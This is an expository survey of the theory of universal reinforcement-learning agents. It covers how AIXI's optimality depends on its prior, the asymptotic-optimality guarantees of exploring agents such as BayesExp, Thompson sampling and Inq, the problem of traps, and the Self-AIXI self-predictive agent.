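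Leike and Hutter describe how a dogmatic prior can affect AIXI in simple tasks. AIXI can get stuck on any button in the button machine, or in any loop in a Markov decision process, if the expected reward isn't zero. In a prediction task with a reward of 1 for every correct bit, the prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then receives an average reward of 1/3 per step, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2.

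AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it looks only one step ahead. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent as too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. When π is about to make a prediction that is probably wrong, following π has almost no expected reward on that step, so the agent deviates. An agent with a longer horizon keeps following π because it also counts the reward from π's later correct predictions.

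Another version of the result needs no condition on how well π does. For any computable policy π and any ε > 0, some universal prior makes AIXI's value, measured from the first step, differ from π's by less than ε in every environment. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the prior only has to make AIXI copy π for 66 steps. There are finitely many possible histories up to that length, and π has a positive value in ξ after each of them, so the designer can set the dogmatic threshold below the smallest of these values. The same reasoning shows that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior.

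### What happens to the claims of optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

with each value taken from the first step. This is just the value of π in the mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Hutter had earlier called a policy "balanced Pareto optimal" if its gains over any other policy, weighted by the prior, are at least as large as its losses. That turns out to be the same condition.

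The score depends on the prior in the formula, but the agent may have been built with a different prior. Leike and Hutter proved that this mismatch can cause problems in three ways.

- *A stupid AIXI.* Start with the policy that minimises expected reward in ξ. Copying its actions for long enough in a lookup table gives a computable policy with almost the same score. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow the table, and its intelligence as measured by ξ is arbitrarily close to the minimum.
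- *A rigged test.* Take an ordinary AIXI and look at its first action. Add an environment in which that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, and give it a weight of 0.999. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.
- *A genius that does nothing.* For any computable policy, some universal prior puts its score within ε of the maximum. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

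Plain Pareto optimality doesn't depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has it in any class that contains all computable environments.

The proof starts with a policy π and a rival that is supposed to beat it. Because the two policies differ, there is a history, consistent with both, after which they choose different actions. The proof then uses an environment that replays the percepts of that history and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't beat it everywhere. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs to store only one finite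 history and one action.

For example, "always green" and "always red" differ at the first step. "Always green" does better in an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the first press is green, and "always red" does better if the colours are swapped, so neither policy dominates the other. The environment in the proof needs only finitely many hidden states, so restricting the class to finite partially observable processes doesn't fix the problem with the criterion.

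Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a "relative theory of intelligence" that depends on the choice of reference machine. Hutter invented AIXI and proved most of the results that this conclusion weakens, so it is unlikely to stem from hostility to the theory.

### Why prediction copes with a bad prior

Changing the reference machine does much less damage to a passive predictor than it can do to AIXI. The dogmatic mixture with ε = 0.1 includes ξ with weight 0.05, so no environment's weight falls by more than a factor of 20. If a predictor's prior changes by the same factor, a limit of 20 wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence rises to 24. The same change in weights can permanently determine AIXI's behaviour.

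A predictor sees the outcome whatever it decides, as in the umbrella example, so experience lowers the weight of a bad hypothesis. AIXI's bad hypothesis is about what would happen if it acted differently, and the hypothesis keeps AIXI from taking the actions that would test it.

The prior can also cause poor predictions over short periods. If the universal machine has no programs shorter than a million bits, the predictor isn't guaranteed to make fewer than a million errors in the first million steps. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a universal prior can distribute its predictions arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length. The predictor recovers after that, but AIXI may not.

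### Are such priors too contrived to matter?

The objection that nobody would build an agent with a dogmatic prior has considerable force. Suppose an ordinary prior gives the hell-for-deviators environment a share v of the agent's belief. Deviating is then worth at most 1 − v, so the argument forces the agent to obey π only if the agent expects more than that from obeying. If v is one in a million, the expected value of obeying must exceed 0.999999. Holding an agent to a mediocre policy therefore requires an enormous weight on one peculiar environment.

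But the reply doesn't apply to Orseau's theorem, which holds for every universal prior, or to cases where a modest weight tips a close decision. In the earlier safe-or-risky example, a weight of about 0.13 on a trap was enough to permanently stop the agent from exploring. The dogmatic prior is best seen as an extreme case of a problem that ordinary Bayesian agents have in milder forms.

"Contrived" is also hard to define in terms of a machine's outputs. Leike describes a third bad prior, the Gödel prior, aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. AIXItl searches for short proofs that a policy's claimed value isn't exaggerated, and follows the policy with the highest proved value. The Gödel prior uses a reference machine modified to search for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and report an impossibly high reward if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the modified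 machine gives exactly the same outputs as the original. But proving that any policy's claimed value isn't exaggerated now requires proving that arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore never verifies any policy and has no action to take. Because the two machines assign identical weights to everything, no rule about weights could exclude the modified machine while allowing the original.

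### The search for a natural machine

If everyone accepted some reference machine as natural, the bad priors would be mistakes to avoid. In a LessWrong discussion titled *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant granted that there is a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors, and another asked for a definition.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify a natural choice of universal machine. Some machines can be simulated with shorter programs than others. He considered a random walk from machine to machine in which short simulation programs are more likely than long ones. If the share of time spent on each machine settled to a stationary distribution, the most visited machines could be considered the natural ones. Müller found that no stationary distribution exists.

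A more modest idea is to pick a familiar machine and accept only machines that can simulate it, and be simulated by it, with short programs. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since simulating the ordinary machine on the indifferent one takes m extra bits. The rule is much less effective against dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's figures, running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only 4 extra bits for ε = 0.1 and 10 for ε = 0.001. A program that simulates the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one has to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε. A complicated π makes this program long, but "always press green" adds very little. The rule therefore excludes elaborate dogmas but not simple ones. It also doesn't specify which familiar machine to start from.

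Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) give up on absolute simplicity and measure description length from an "information vantage point", a universal computer that can look up everything its designer has access to, such as installed software, stored data and the web. A short program can fetch any better programming language that the designer can access, so the original choice of machine matters less. They prove that another predictor can do better than theirs only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that is missing from the vantage point. For example, a predictor with next year's football results in its code would do better at predicting them, but nobody can write that predictor today.

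This is probably the best answer so far for prediction, though Ebtekar and colleagues note that several philosophers still dispute Solomonoff's method as a standard for induction. It doesn't solve the problem for action, because the theorem is about log loss and holds only up to an additive constant. Mixing in a dogmatic environment with ε = 0.1 raises the log loss by at most 4.3 bits, so a dogmatic prior satisfies the same theorem with a slightly larger constant. The theorem therefore can't rule out failures that add only a few bits of log loss.

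### Was optimality ever more than relative?

Defenders can also say that AIXI was only meant to be optimal relative to its prior. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, claim only that AIXI is optimal on average under the universal prior. They also report, without treating it as a defect, that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough. Orseau used this behaviour to refute Hutter's conjecture. Whether it counts as a success or a failure depends on whether one judges the agent by its average performance across environments or by its performance in the one it is in.

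The theorem that AIXI is optimal relative to its prior is correct, and Leike and Hutter's results don't contradict it. But for any policy and any finite lifetime, there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. This holds even for doing nothing or pressing buttons at random from a fixed list, so being optimal relative to some universal prior doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent. AIXI's optimality is significant only if its particular prior is sensible, and the theorem gives no reason to think it is.

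Genewein and colleagues partly concede this. They note that researchers often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice. They suggest training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data as possible from sources of interest, so that its starting assumptions come from the actual world. This might weaken a dogma if the data include many agents that abandoned a routine and did well. It wouldn't remove the good-enough effect, since an agent with a well-informed prior still stops experimenting when it expects to lose more reward than it would gain.

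Leike and Hutter trace both kinds of failure to the same cause. A discounting agent has to start exploiting early, when it still knows little and depends heavily on its prior. If it then explores too little, the prior's biases persist. They suggest adding exploration that the agent's prior doesn't justify, though this has drawbacks of its own.

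## Agents built to explore until they are optimal

An agent gives up some expected reward each time it explores more than its prior justifies. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter asked how much exploration long-run optimality requires and whether an agent can explore that much without losing too much reward. They considered all deterministic computable environments, and mostly deterministic policies. The answer depends on how strong a form of optimality is required and on how fast the agent's horizon grows.

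### Too little exploration or too much

The argument against strong optimality needs only two actions, up and down. In a simple environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose an agent chooses down three times in a row infinitely often. At the start of each such run, its value is at most 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36, while the optimal value is 0.5. The gap between them doesn't go to zero, so a strongly optimal agent must stop making such runs after some step T.

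A second environment is identical to the plain one until step T. After that, once the agent presses down three times in a row, the third down and all later ones give a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run after T, so it sees what it would see in the plain environment and gets at most 1/2 per step. Pressing down from then on would have value 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent's value stays at least 0.31 below optimal forever.

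No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, because an agent that keeps exploring fails in the plain environment and an agent that stops exploring fails in the other environment. The proof works for every computable discount function and uses runs long enough to cover a quarter of the remaining discount weight.

Weak optimality allows rare experiments, so with γ = 0.9 an agent can keep making its three-step runs at longer and longer intervals. This stops working when the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. With discount weights of 1/(k(k+1)), half of the weight that remains at step t lies beyond step 2t. In Lattimore and Hutter's environment, the action "down" gives a reward of 1/4, and the reward of 1 becomes available only after the agent chooses "down" at every step from some step t to step 2t. An experiment that starts at step t therefore takes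 t steps, so one that starts at step one million takes a million.

Each of these experiments takes up half of the agent's life so far and raises the running average of its gap to at least 1/64. A weakly optimal agent therefore can't perform infinitely many of them. But if it stops experimenting, its gap stays at least 1/8 forever in an environment where a late run would have led to higher reward. With this discount, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal.

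The third negative result is that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal in every computable environment, whatever the discount. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something else and 0 when it follows the policy, so the policy's gap there is 1 at every step. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* notes that a simple modification extends the argument against strong optimality to computable policies that use random numbers. For instance, with two actions, the environment can calculate how likely the policy is to take each one and reward only the less likely one, so the policy collects at most about half of the available reward.

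Lattimore and Hutter did not think this ruined the prospects for building general agents. The hostile environment has to contain a copy of the policy it defeats, and is about as complex as that policy. Most of the world isn't set up to defeat one particular agent. They did see a difficulty if the environment contains other learning agents, because each side might then need to become more complex than the other.

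### Random bursts of exploration

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal policy. The agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and usually acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step t, it has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of exploration, in which it chooses actions by coin toss for log t steps.

The bursts take up only about 100 of the first million steps on average, if the logarithms are natural. They also become longer than any fixed effective horizon, which matters because some experiments succeed only after many correct actions in a row.

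The first environment that fits can change only finitely often, because a refuted environment is never chosen again and the agent never moves past the true one. The agent therefore settles on some environment ν. Suppose the optimal policy for ν were clearly worse than the true optimum on a share of steps that does not shrink to zero. A burst starts at step t with probability 1/t, and these probabilities have an infinite sum over those steps, so infinitely many bursts would start there. Each would have a fixed positive chance of copying the true optimal policy for a whole effective horizon, so one eventually would. The resulting percepts would contradict ν, which is impossible because ν fits the whole history.

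The fixed chance can be tiny. For γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is 22 steps, and the proof requires 23 coin tosses to match the optimal actions, which happens in about one burst in 8 million. The expected number of bursts by step t is about the natural logarithm of t, so it reaches 8 million only after a number of steps with more than three million digits.

The policy uses random numbers, but a fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness can replace them, so a deterministic policy can also be weakly optimal. The policy is not computable, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. A computer with a source of random numbers could run the policy for a smaller class that a program can list, such as finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

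Lattimore and Hutter expected that similar bursts of exploration would make AIXI weakly optimal too. Later agents mostly replaced the coin tosses with better-informed exploration.

### BayesExp: exploring when there is much to learn

Lattimore's *Theory of general reinforcement learning* studies how fast an agent with unlimited computation can learn, and in how large a class of environments. One result is BayesExp, which combines AIXI with a knowledge-seeking agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter had designed. The knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward and looks for the experiment that will change its beliefs most.

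The measure of change is the information gain. If the agent has history h and then experiences h′, the gain is

IG = Σ w(ν | hh′) · ln( w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h) )

where the sum runs over all candidates ν. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old ones. In the button machine with equal weights, one press of red moves the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, one way or the other, and the gain is 0.19. A press of green has a gain of 0. So does a button that pays at random with known odds, even though nobody can predict its next reward. An agent that sought surprising percepts instead of information would find that button fascinating.

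BayesExp uses a threshold εₜ that slowly falls to zero. At step t it calculates the largest expected information gain that any policy can achieve within the effective horizon for the tolerance εₜ. If this exceeds εₜ, the agent follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and checks again.

BayesExp exploits only when every policy's expected information gain is small. This gain is the weighted average divergence between each candidate environment's predictions for the policy and the mixture's. The weight of the true environment μ stays above some positive number, so when the average is close to zero for every policy, the mixture accurately predicts what each policy would lead to in μ within the horizon. AIXI can remain worse than another policy only if the mixture underestimates that policy's value, and BayesExp removes that underestimate.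 The Bayes-optimal actions BayesExp takes while exploiting are therefore nearly optimal in μ.

The agent also has to spend most of its time exploiting. The total information an agent can expect to gain in its lifetime is at most the entropy of the prior, which is the average of ln(1/w(ν)) under the prior. Each exploration phase before step t has an expected gain above εₜ, so the expected number of these phases is at most the entropy divided by εₜ. This expectation is taken under the mixture, and dividing the bound by w(μ) gives a bound for the true environment.

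For two equally likely candidates, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. With γ = 0.9 and εₜ = 1/√t, exploration takes up at most about 9% of the first million steps and 1.2% of the first 100 million. This share goes to zero if the horizon grows more slowly than time and the threshold falls slowly enough. Under these conditions, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every countable class, including those with stochastic environments.

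BayesExp behaves differently from AIXI when a promising hypothesis has very little weight. In the safe-or-risky choice without a trap, suppose environment A, where the risky action is better, has a weight of one in a million. With γ = 0.9, that is far too little for AIXI to try the risky action. For BayesExp, one try has an expected information gain of about 0.000015. With εₜ = 1/√t, the threshold drops below that gain near step 4.6 billion, and BayesExp then tries the action.

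BayesExp is deterministic, so by the theorem about deterministic policies it can't be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. It ignores reward during an exploration phase, so the gap between its value and the optimal value can be large until the phase ends.

The exploration is also more thorough than a reward-seeking agent needs. Leike and colleagues object that learning to predict the results of every policy means studying even the parts of the environment that the agent knows have low reward. An agent with a well-paid job might spend months in an archive without pay because it can't yet predict what the archive contains.

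*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) presents a related algorithm with a finite-time guarantee. The algorithm combines the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring policy and achieves the best possible worst-case sample complexity in a very general class of environments. It also adapts when its environment is easier than the worst case.

### Thompson sampling: acting on one hypothesis at a time

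William Thompson proposed a simpler way to explore in 1933, for choosing among a few options with unknown success rates. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments. The agent again uses a sequence εₜ that falls to zero, and repeats two steps:

1. It draws one environment ρ at random, according to its current weights.
2. It follows the optimal policy for ρ for a full effective horizon with tolerance εₜ, then draws again.

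AIXI averages over environments and then chooses a policy, whereas a Thompson sampler draws one environment at random, according to its weight, and follows the optimal policy for it. The sampler therefore tries any policy that might be the best one. In the example where A has a weight of one in a million, it tries the risky action after about a million draws on average. If A is true, it then takes that action for ever.

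Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for every countable class and every discount function. Intuitively, this is because the candidates fall into three groups. For some, the optimal policy is also nearly optimal in μ, so drawing one of them does no harm. Others overestimate the reward available in μ, and they lose weight when the agent draws them and receives less than they predicted. The rest underestimate it. Drawing one of these may teach the agent nothing, but they lose weight whenever the agent draws a candidate from the first group and does better than they predicted. The first group always contains μ, whose weight doesn't vanish.

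This reasoning is hard to make precise when rewards are random, because a disappointing reward may just be bad luck. The proof instead starts from the merging theorem for on-policy predictions. Among candidates that keep noticeable weight, predictions about what will happen under the Thompson sampler's own policy converge. The sampler also has some probability of following each such candidate's optimal policy. If ν has weight 0.1, the agent draws it twice in a row with probability 0.01, in which case it follows ν's optimal policy for at least a full horizon from any step of the first phase. If predictions about the results of ν's policy differed by 0.3, predictions about the sampler's own percepts would therefore differ by at least 0.003. Since differences in predictions about the sampler's percepts vanish, differences in predictions about ν's policy must vanish too.

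Write π_μ and π_ρ for the optimal policies in μ and in the drawn environment ρ. Late in the agent's life, with high probability,

V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ)

The two approximations hold because μ and ρ agree about the results of both policies. The inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. The left end is the highest value any policy has in μ, and the right end is the value of the policy the agent follows, so the agent is nearly optimal. The agreement concerns only policies that are optimal for some candidate, so a Thompson sampler, unlike BayesExp, need not learn what every policy would do.

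Committing to a policy for a whole horizon prevents strong optimality. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, an agent that stays put receives a reward of 1/2 per step. If it leaves, it gets no reward at first, and can then either turn back immediately or go further, which means another step without reward. In the true environment, going further gains the agent nothing. In other candidate environments, going further after some step k leads to a reward of 1.

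The agent cannot rule out candidates with a late k by staying put, so it draws such a candidate infinitely often. Once it has left, the history shows what kind of candidate it drew, and it is certain to go further even though turning back would be better. With γ = 0.9, its gap at that moment is at least 0.045. The probability of being at such a moment goes to zero, which is enough for optimality in mean. Leike and colleagues expected that an agent that drew a new candidate at every step might be strongly optimal under strong assumptions about the discount.

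Whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal is less clear than later papers suggest. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* both describe it as weakly optimal and cite the 2016 paper, but that paper proves optimality in mean and leaves weak optimality open. Neither property implies the other. Optimality in mean doesn't guarantee weak optimality because long experiments can become ever less likely and still happen infinitely often, each time taking up a large share of the agent's life so far.

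When the horizon grows in proportion to age, the running average of a Thompson sampler's gap fails to converge to zero for some classes. One example uses the discount weights 1/(k(k+1)) and a class containing an environment in which up pays 1/2 and down pays 1/4, along with variants in which a run of downs from some t to 2t, begun after step k, unlocks a reward of 1. If the first environment is the true one, the sampler draws an unrefuted variant infinitely often and wastes the steps from t to 2t each time, which keeps the average from converging to zero. This example does not settle the case of geometric discounting.

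Thompson sampling can also earn much less reward than Bayes-optimal planning. In an example adapted from Leike and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of 0.95, one of 100 others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps pressing the 0.95 button. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 of the other buttons before it finds the best one, which gives only 0.05 more per step.

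Suppose there is also a button that gives no reward but displays the number of the best button. With γ = 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent presses it immediately, because one step without reward followed by a reward of 1 on every later step is worth 0.99. A Thompson sampler never presses it, because each candidate environment already specifies which button is best, so none of their optimal policies includes pressing the display button. Citing work by Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári, Leike and colleagues describe this as a possibly fundamental flaw, since the most efficient exploration sometimes requires an action that the agent knows to be suboptimal.

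BayesExp would find that button, but it would also study things that don't affect reward. Leike tried to define the right amount of exploration in *Exploration Potential* (2016). The exploration potential is the average absolute deviation, under the agent's weights, of the value of the candidates' optimal policies. It goes to zero if and only if the agent learns to act optimally. Because its unit is reward, an agent can compare it directly with the reward it would lose by experimenting, which it can't do with information gain.

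### Optimistic agents

An optimistic agent picks the candidate environment with the highest optimal value among those that fit its history, rather than averaging over them or choosing one at random. It then follows the optimal policy for that environment until its percepts contradict the choice. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) studied such agents in general environments. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* summarises their results as sample-complexity bounds for deterministic environments and asymptotic results for stochastic ones.

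In a finite deterministic class, counting the agent's mistakes is easy. The true environment always fits the history, so the chosen candidate promises at least as much as the true optimum. If the candidate's predictions hold for the whole effective horizon with tolerance ε, the agent receives the promised rewards over that time, and its gap is at most ε. The gap can be larger only during the last horizon before a contradiction. Each contradiction eliminates a candidate, so with N candidates the number of steps with a gap above ε is at most

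(N − 1) · H

where H is the effective horizon. For 100 candidates, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1/8, this comes to 1,980 steps. After the last contradiction the agent is exactly optimal. The explicit bound for MERL with the same numbers was about 10¹⁴ steps, because MERL has to cope with chance.

In a stochastic environment, one percept rarely refutes a candidate. The agent can instead drop a candidate once the history is far less probable under it than under some other candidate, for example less than a ten-thousandth as probable. With that threshold and 100 candidates, the chance of ever dropping the true one is below 1%. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability rather than with probability one.

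Optimism works badly in very large classes of environments. In the class of all computable environments, there is always one consistent with the history in which some action the agent hasn't yet tried at this point leads to a reward of 1 forever. An optimistic agent could spend its whole life testing such possibilities. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, optimism gives weak asymptotic optimality in a restricted set of environments.

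### Inq: exploring without commitment

The 2011 theorem ruling out strong asymptotic optimality applied only to deterministic policies, and whether a randomized policy could achieve it remained open until 2019. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed that one could, using an agent called Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. When the agent's horizon is bounded, the gap between Inq's value and the optimal value goes to zero with probability one in every computable environment, including stochastic ones.

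Exploring at random on a simple schedule is not enough. Suppose an agent takes a random action with probability 1/t at step t, and can discover something important only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. The agent will therefore almost surely explore at only finitely many of them, and may never make the discovery. If the exploration rate falls more slowly, the same problem arises in environments where the chances to discover something are rarer.

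Inq ties its exploration to what there is to learn. It considers expeditions of every length m. An m-step expedition is the plan for the next m steps with the highest expected information gain, and it includes instructions for how to react to what the agent sees on the way. At every step, for each m and each k below m, Inq takes the action prescribed by the m-step expedition that began k steps ago with probability

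ρ = min( 1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected information gain of that expedition )

where η is a positive constant. The rest of the time it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term in the bracket keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It limits a one-step expedition to 1/2 and a ten-step expedition to 1/1,100 for each starting point.

To complete a ten-step expedition, Inq has to choose it ten times in a row, each time by a separate draw. After the first step, Inq will most likely go back to exploiting, so starting an expedition hardly lowers its expected reward. This is why the gap between its value and the optimal value goes to zero. BayesExp and Thompson sampling commit to long experiments in advance, so their value drops each time they start one.

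The proof has four steps:

1. *Exploration of each length dies out.* Inq completes an m-step expedition with probability at least ρᵐ, and the expected information gain is then at least ρ/η. The prior's entropy S limits the total gain, and so the expected sum of ρᵐ⁺¹ over the agent's whole life is at most mηS/w(μ). This sum is finite, so ρ goes to zero.
2. *All exploration together dies out.* Expeditions of 100 steps or more never have a total probability above 1/100, whatever the agent has left to learn. The shorter ones form a finite set, and each of their probabilities goes to zero.
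3. *The mixture becomes accurate for every plan.* When even the most informative m-step expedition has almost nothing to teach, the mixture must agree with μ about the next m steps under any policy.
4. *Exploiting becomes optimal.* With a bounded horizon, accuracy over a fixed number of steps is enough to make the Bayes-optimal action nearly optimal in μ, and Inq almost always takes it.

The first step needs a prior with finite entropy, so Cohen, Catt and Hutter use weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), where ε is a small positive number, instead of the usual 2^(−K(ν)).

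In the example where A has a weight of one in a million and η = 1, the one-step expedition alone makes Inq try the risky action within about 67,000 steps on average. But for two equally likely candidates, the bound in the first step would allow about 4 × 10³⁴ steps on which the probability of a ten-step expedition is still at its maximum, so the theorem gives no useful rate.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter suspect that Inq would not be strongly optimal with a horizon that grows without limit. Its predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but the horizon could grow faster than the number of steps they accurately cover. They tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal for all computable environments. Inq is not computable for the class of all computable environments, and no strongly optimal agent for that class could be, but Inq is computable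 for finite classes.

### The guarantees side by side

| Agent | Class of environments | Grade proved | Discount | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | All deterministic computable | Weak | Geometric | Coin tosses, or a fixed sequence that looks random |
| BayesExp | Any countable class, with a finite-entropy prior | Weak | Horizon grows more slowly than time | None |
| Thompson sampling | Any countable class | In mean | Any | Draws one candidate per horizon |
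| Optimistic agent | Finite, deterministic | Strong, with a bound on mistakes | Geometric for the bound above | None |
| Inq | Any countable class, with a finite-entropy prior | Strong | Bounded horizon | At every step |

Thompson sampling is the only agent in the table that needs no condition on the discount. This matters for the regret guarantee in recoverable environments, since many environments are recoverable only if the horizon grows.

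### Meeting the definition from inside a trap

The definition that all these agents satisfy makes them prone to taking risks that AIXI avoids. In the trap version of the safe-or-risky choice, with a weight of 0.2 on environment A, AIXI stays with the safe action. A Thompson sampler draws A with probability 0.2 each time, so after ten draws there is an 89% chance that it has taken the risk. Inq with η = 1 takes the risk with probability at least 1/2 at every step. An optimist takes it immediately, because A offers the highest reward.

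If the trap is real, then after 1,000 steps AIXI has earned a reward of 500, and an agent that fell into the trap at the start has earned nothing. Both have a gap of 0, because the safe action is the best AIXI can do and no action can help the trapped agent. If A is real, only AIXI has a gap. Asymptotic optimality therefore counts the reward AIXI loses by being cautious in A, but ignores the reward it gains by avoiding the trap in the other environment.

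Leike and colleagues raised this objection against their own theorem. They note that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps and even requires it to explore all of them "because they might contain hidden treasure". However much safe experience the agent has, it cannot rule out a candidate environment in which the trap has become a source of reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later turned this observation into a theorem about the destruction of such agents.

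Lattimore and Hutter already thought in 2011 that this blind spot was probably unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter defend the criterion as a minimum requirement, because one can still ask an agent to make the best of whatever situation it is in.

Leike and colleagues also see a conflict between asymptotic optimality and discounting. An agent with γ = 0.9 initially cares almost only about its first 66 steps, but asymptotic optimality does not constrain how it acts during those steps.

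## Agents that learn the value of their own policy

AIXI, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all need the best policy for some environment. Finding it by expectimax takes a deep search, which the agent must repeat after every percept. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero save some of this work by training a network to predict the moves that their search finds. An agent can go further and replace the deep search with a search one step ahead, predicting its own actions after that step.

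### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defined an agent of this kind, called Self-AIXI. It keeps the usual mixture ξ of environments and a second mixture, ζ, which is a weighted average of policies. Each policy is a hypothesis about how the agent itself behaves, and Bayes' rule updates the policies' weights after each of the agent's actions.

Let Q(ζ, ξ; h, a) be the normalised discounted reward that the agent can expect in ξ if it takes action a after history h and from then on behaves as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI takes the action

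arg max(a) Q(ζ, ξ; h, a)

This formula has a single maximum, while AIXI's planning equation has one for every future step. The agent therefore has to learn the improvement that AIXI gets from the other maxima. The best action is worth at least as much as the average action that ζ predicts. When the agent takes the best action, ζ learns from it and shifts weight towards policies that choose such actions. The next estimate is then the value of a slightly better policy. Reinforcement learning has long used this cycle of evaluation and improvement, which is called policy iteration.

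Catt and colleagues prove several convergence theorems, all of which assume that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class of policies that ζ averages over.

| Conclusion | Kind of convergence | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-AIXI's value in the mixture approaches AIXI's | On average, in every environment of the class | Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy" |
| Self-AIXI's value in the true environment approaches AIXI's | On average | The same, and the mixture's predictions about AIXI's policy become accurate on Self-AIXI's history |
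| Self-AIXI's value approaches the optimum | With probability one | Some policies learn the whole class, and ζ's value in the mixture eventually matches theirs |

The proof of the first result begins with the merging theorem, which applies to policies as well as environments. If the class of policies contains the agent's own, ζ's predictions of the agent's behaviour become accurate along the path the agent takes. Since the agent takes the best single action and ζ comes to predict it, that action gains almost nothing over the behaviour that ζ predicts.

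An agent that can't gain by changing one action might still gain by changing several. To exclude this, Catt and colleagues compare gaps after different actions. Write Δ for the gap, measured in the mixture, between the optimal policy and the policy that ζ predicts. In the form in which the proof uses it, being sensible off-policy means that

E[ max(a) Σ(e) ξ(e | h, a) · Δ(hae) ] ≤ (1 + α) · E[ Δ(hae) ]

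for some α with 1 + α below 1/γ, where E averages over the agent's own histories. On the left, the next action is whichever one leads to the largest gap. On the right, it is the agent's own. For γ = 0.9, the worst action may lead to a gap at most 11% larger than the agent's own action does. If the possible gain from one action is below β, the whole gap is then below β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), or about 18β for α = 0.05.

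Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic classes. They leave the problem of finding an interesting class of policies that contains the agent to later work.

### Sink or swim

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects to both assumptions. A known construction can supply the missing class of policies. The off-policy condition is a more serious problem because, in Wyeth's view, it "essentially assumes the conclusion".

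Wyeth gives the example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but Self-AIXI evaluates the jump by predicting what it would do afterwards, and it may not be confident that it would swim.

Suppose staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step and jumping gives 0. After the jump, swimming gives 1 at every step and sinking gives 0 for ever. With γ = 0.9, jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9. If ζ assigns swimming a probability of q, jumping is worth only 0.9q, so the agent jumps only if q is above 5/9 (about 0.56). If q is 0.3, it stays on the island for ever, even if it knows exactly how the water behaves. It underestimates the probability that it would swim, since a single step of planning in the water would be enough to make it do so. Staying put doesn't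 correct this error, because it gives no evidence for or against policies that differ only in the water.

On the island, the gap of the predicted policy is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. In the water it is 1 − q, or 0.7 for q = 0.3, which is 75% larger. The off-policy condition allows an increase of less than 11.2%, so it requires q to be above 5/9, the same level of trust at which the agent would have jumped anyway. In this example, at least, Wyeth's criticism is right. Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a more transparent one, but has since marked the proof as broken because it doesn't account for the fact that the agent can underestimate actions it doesn't take.

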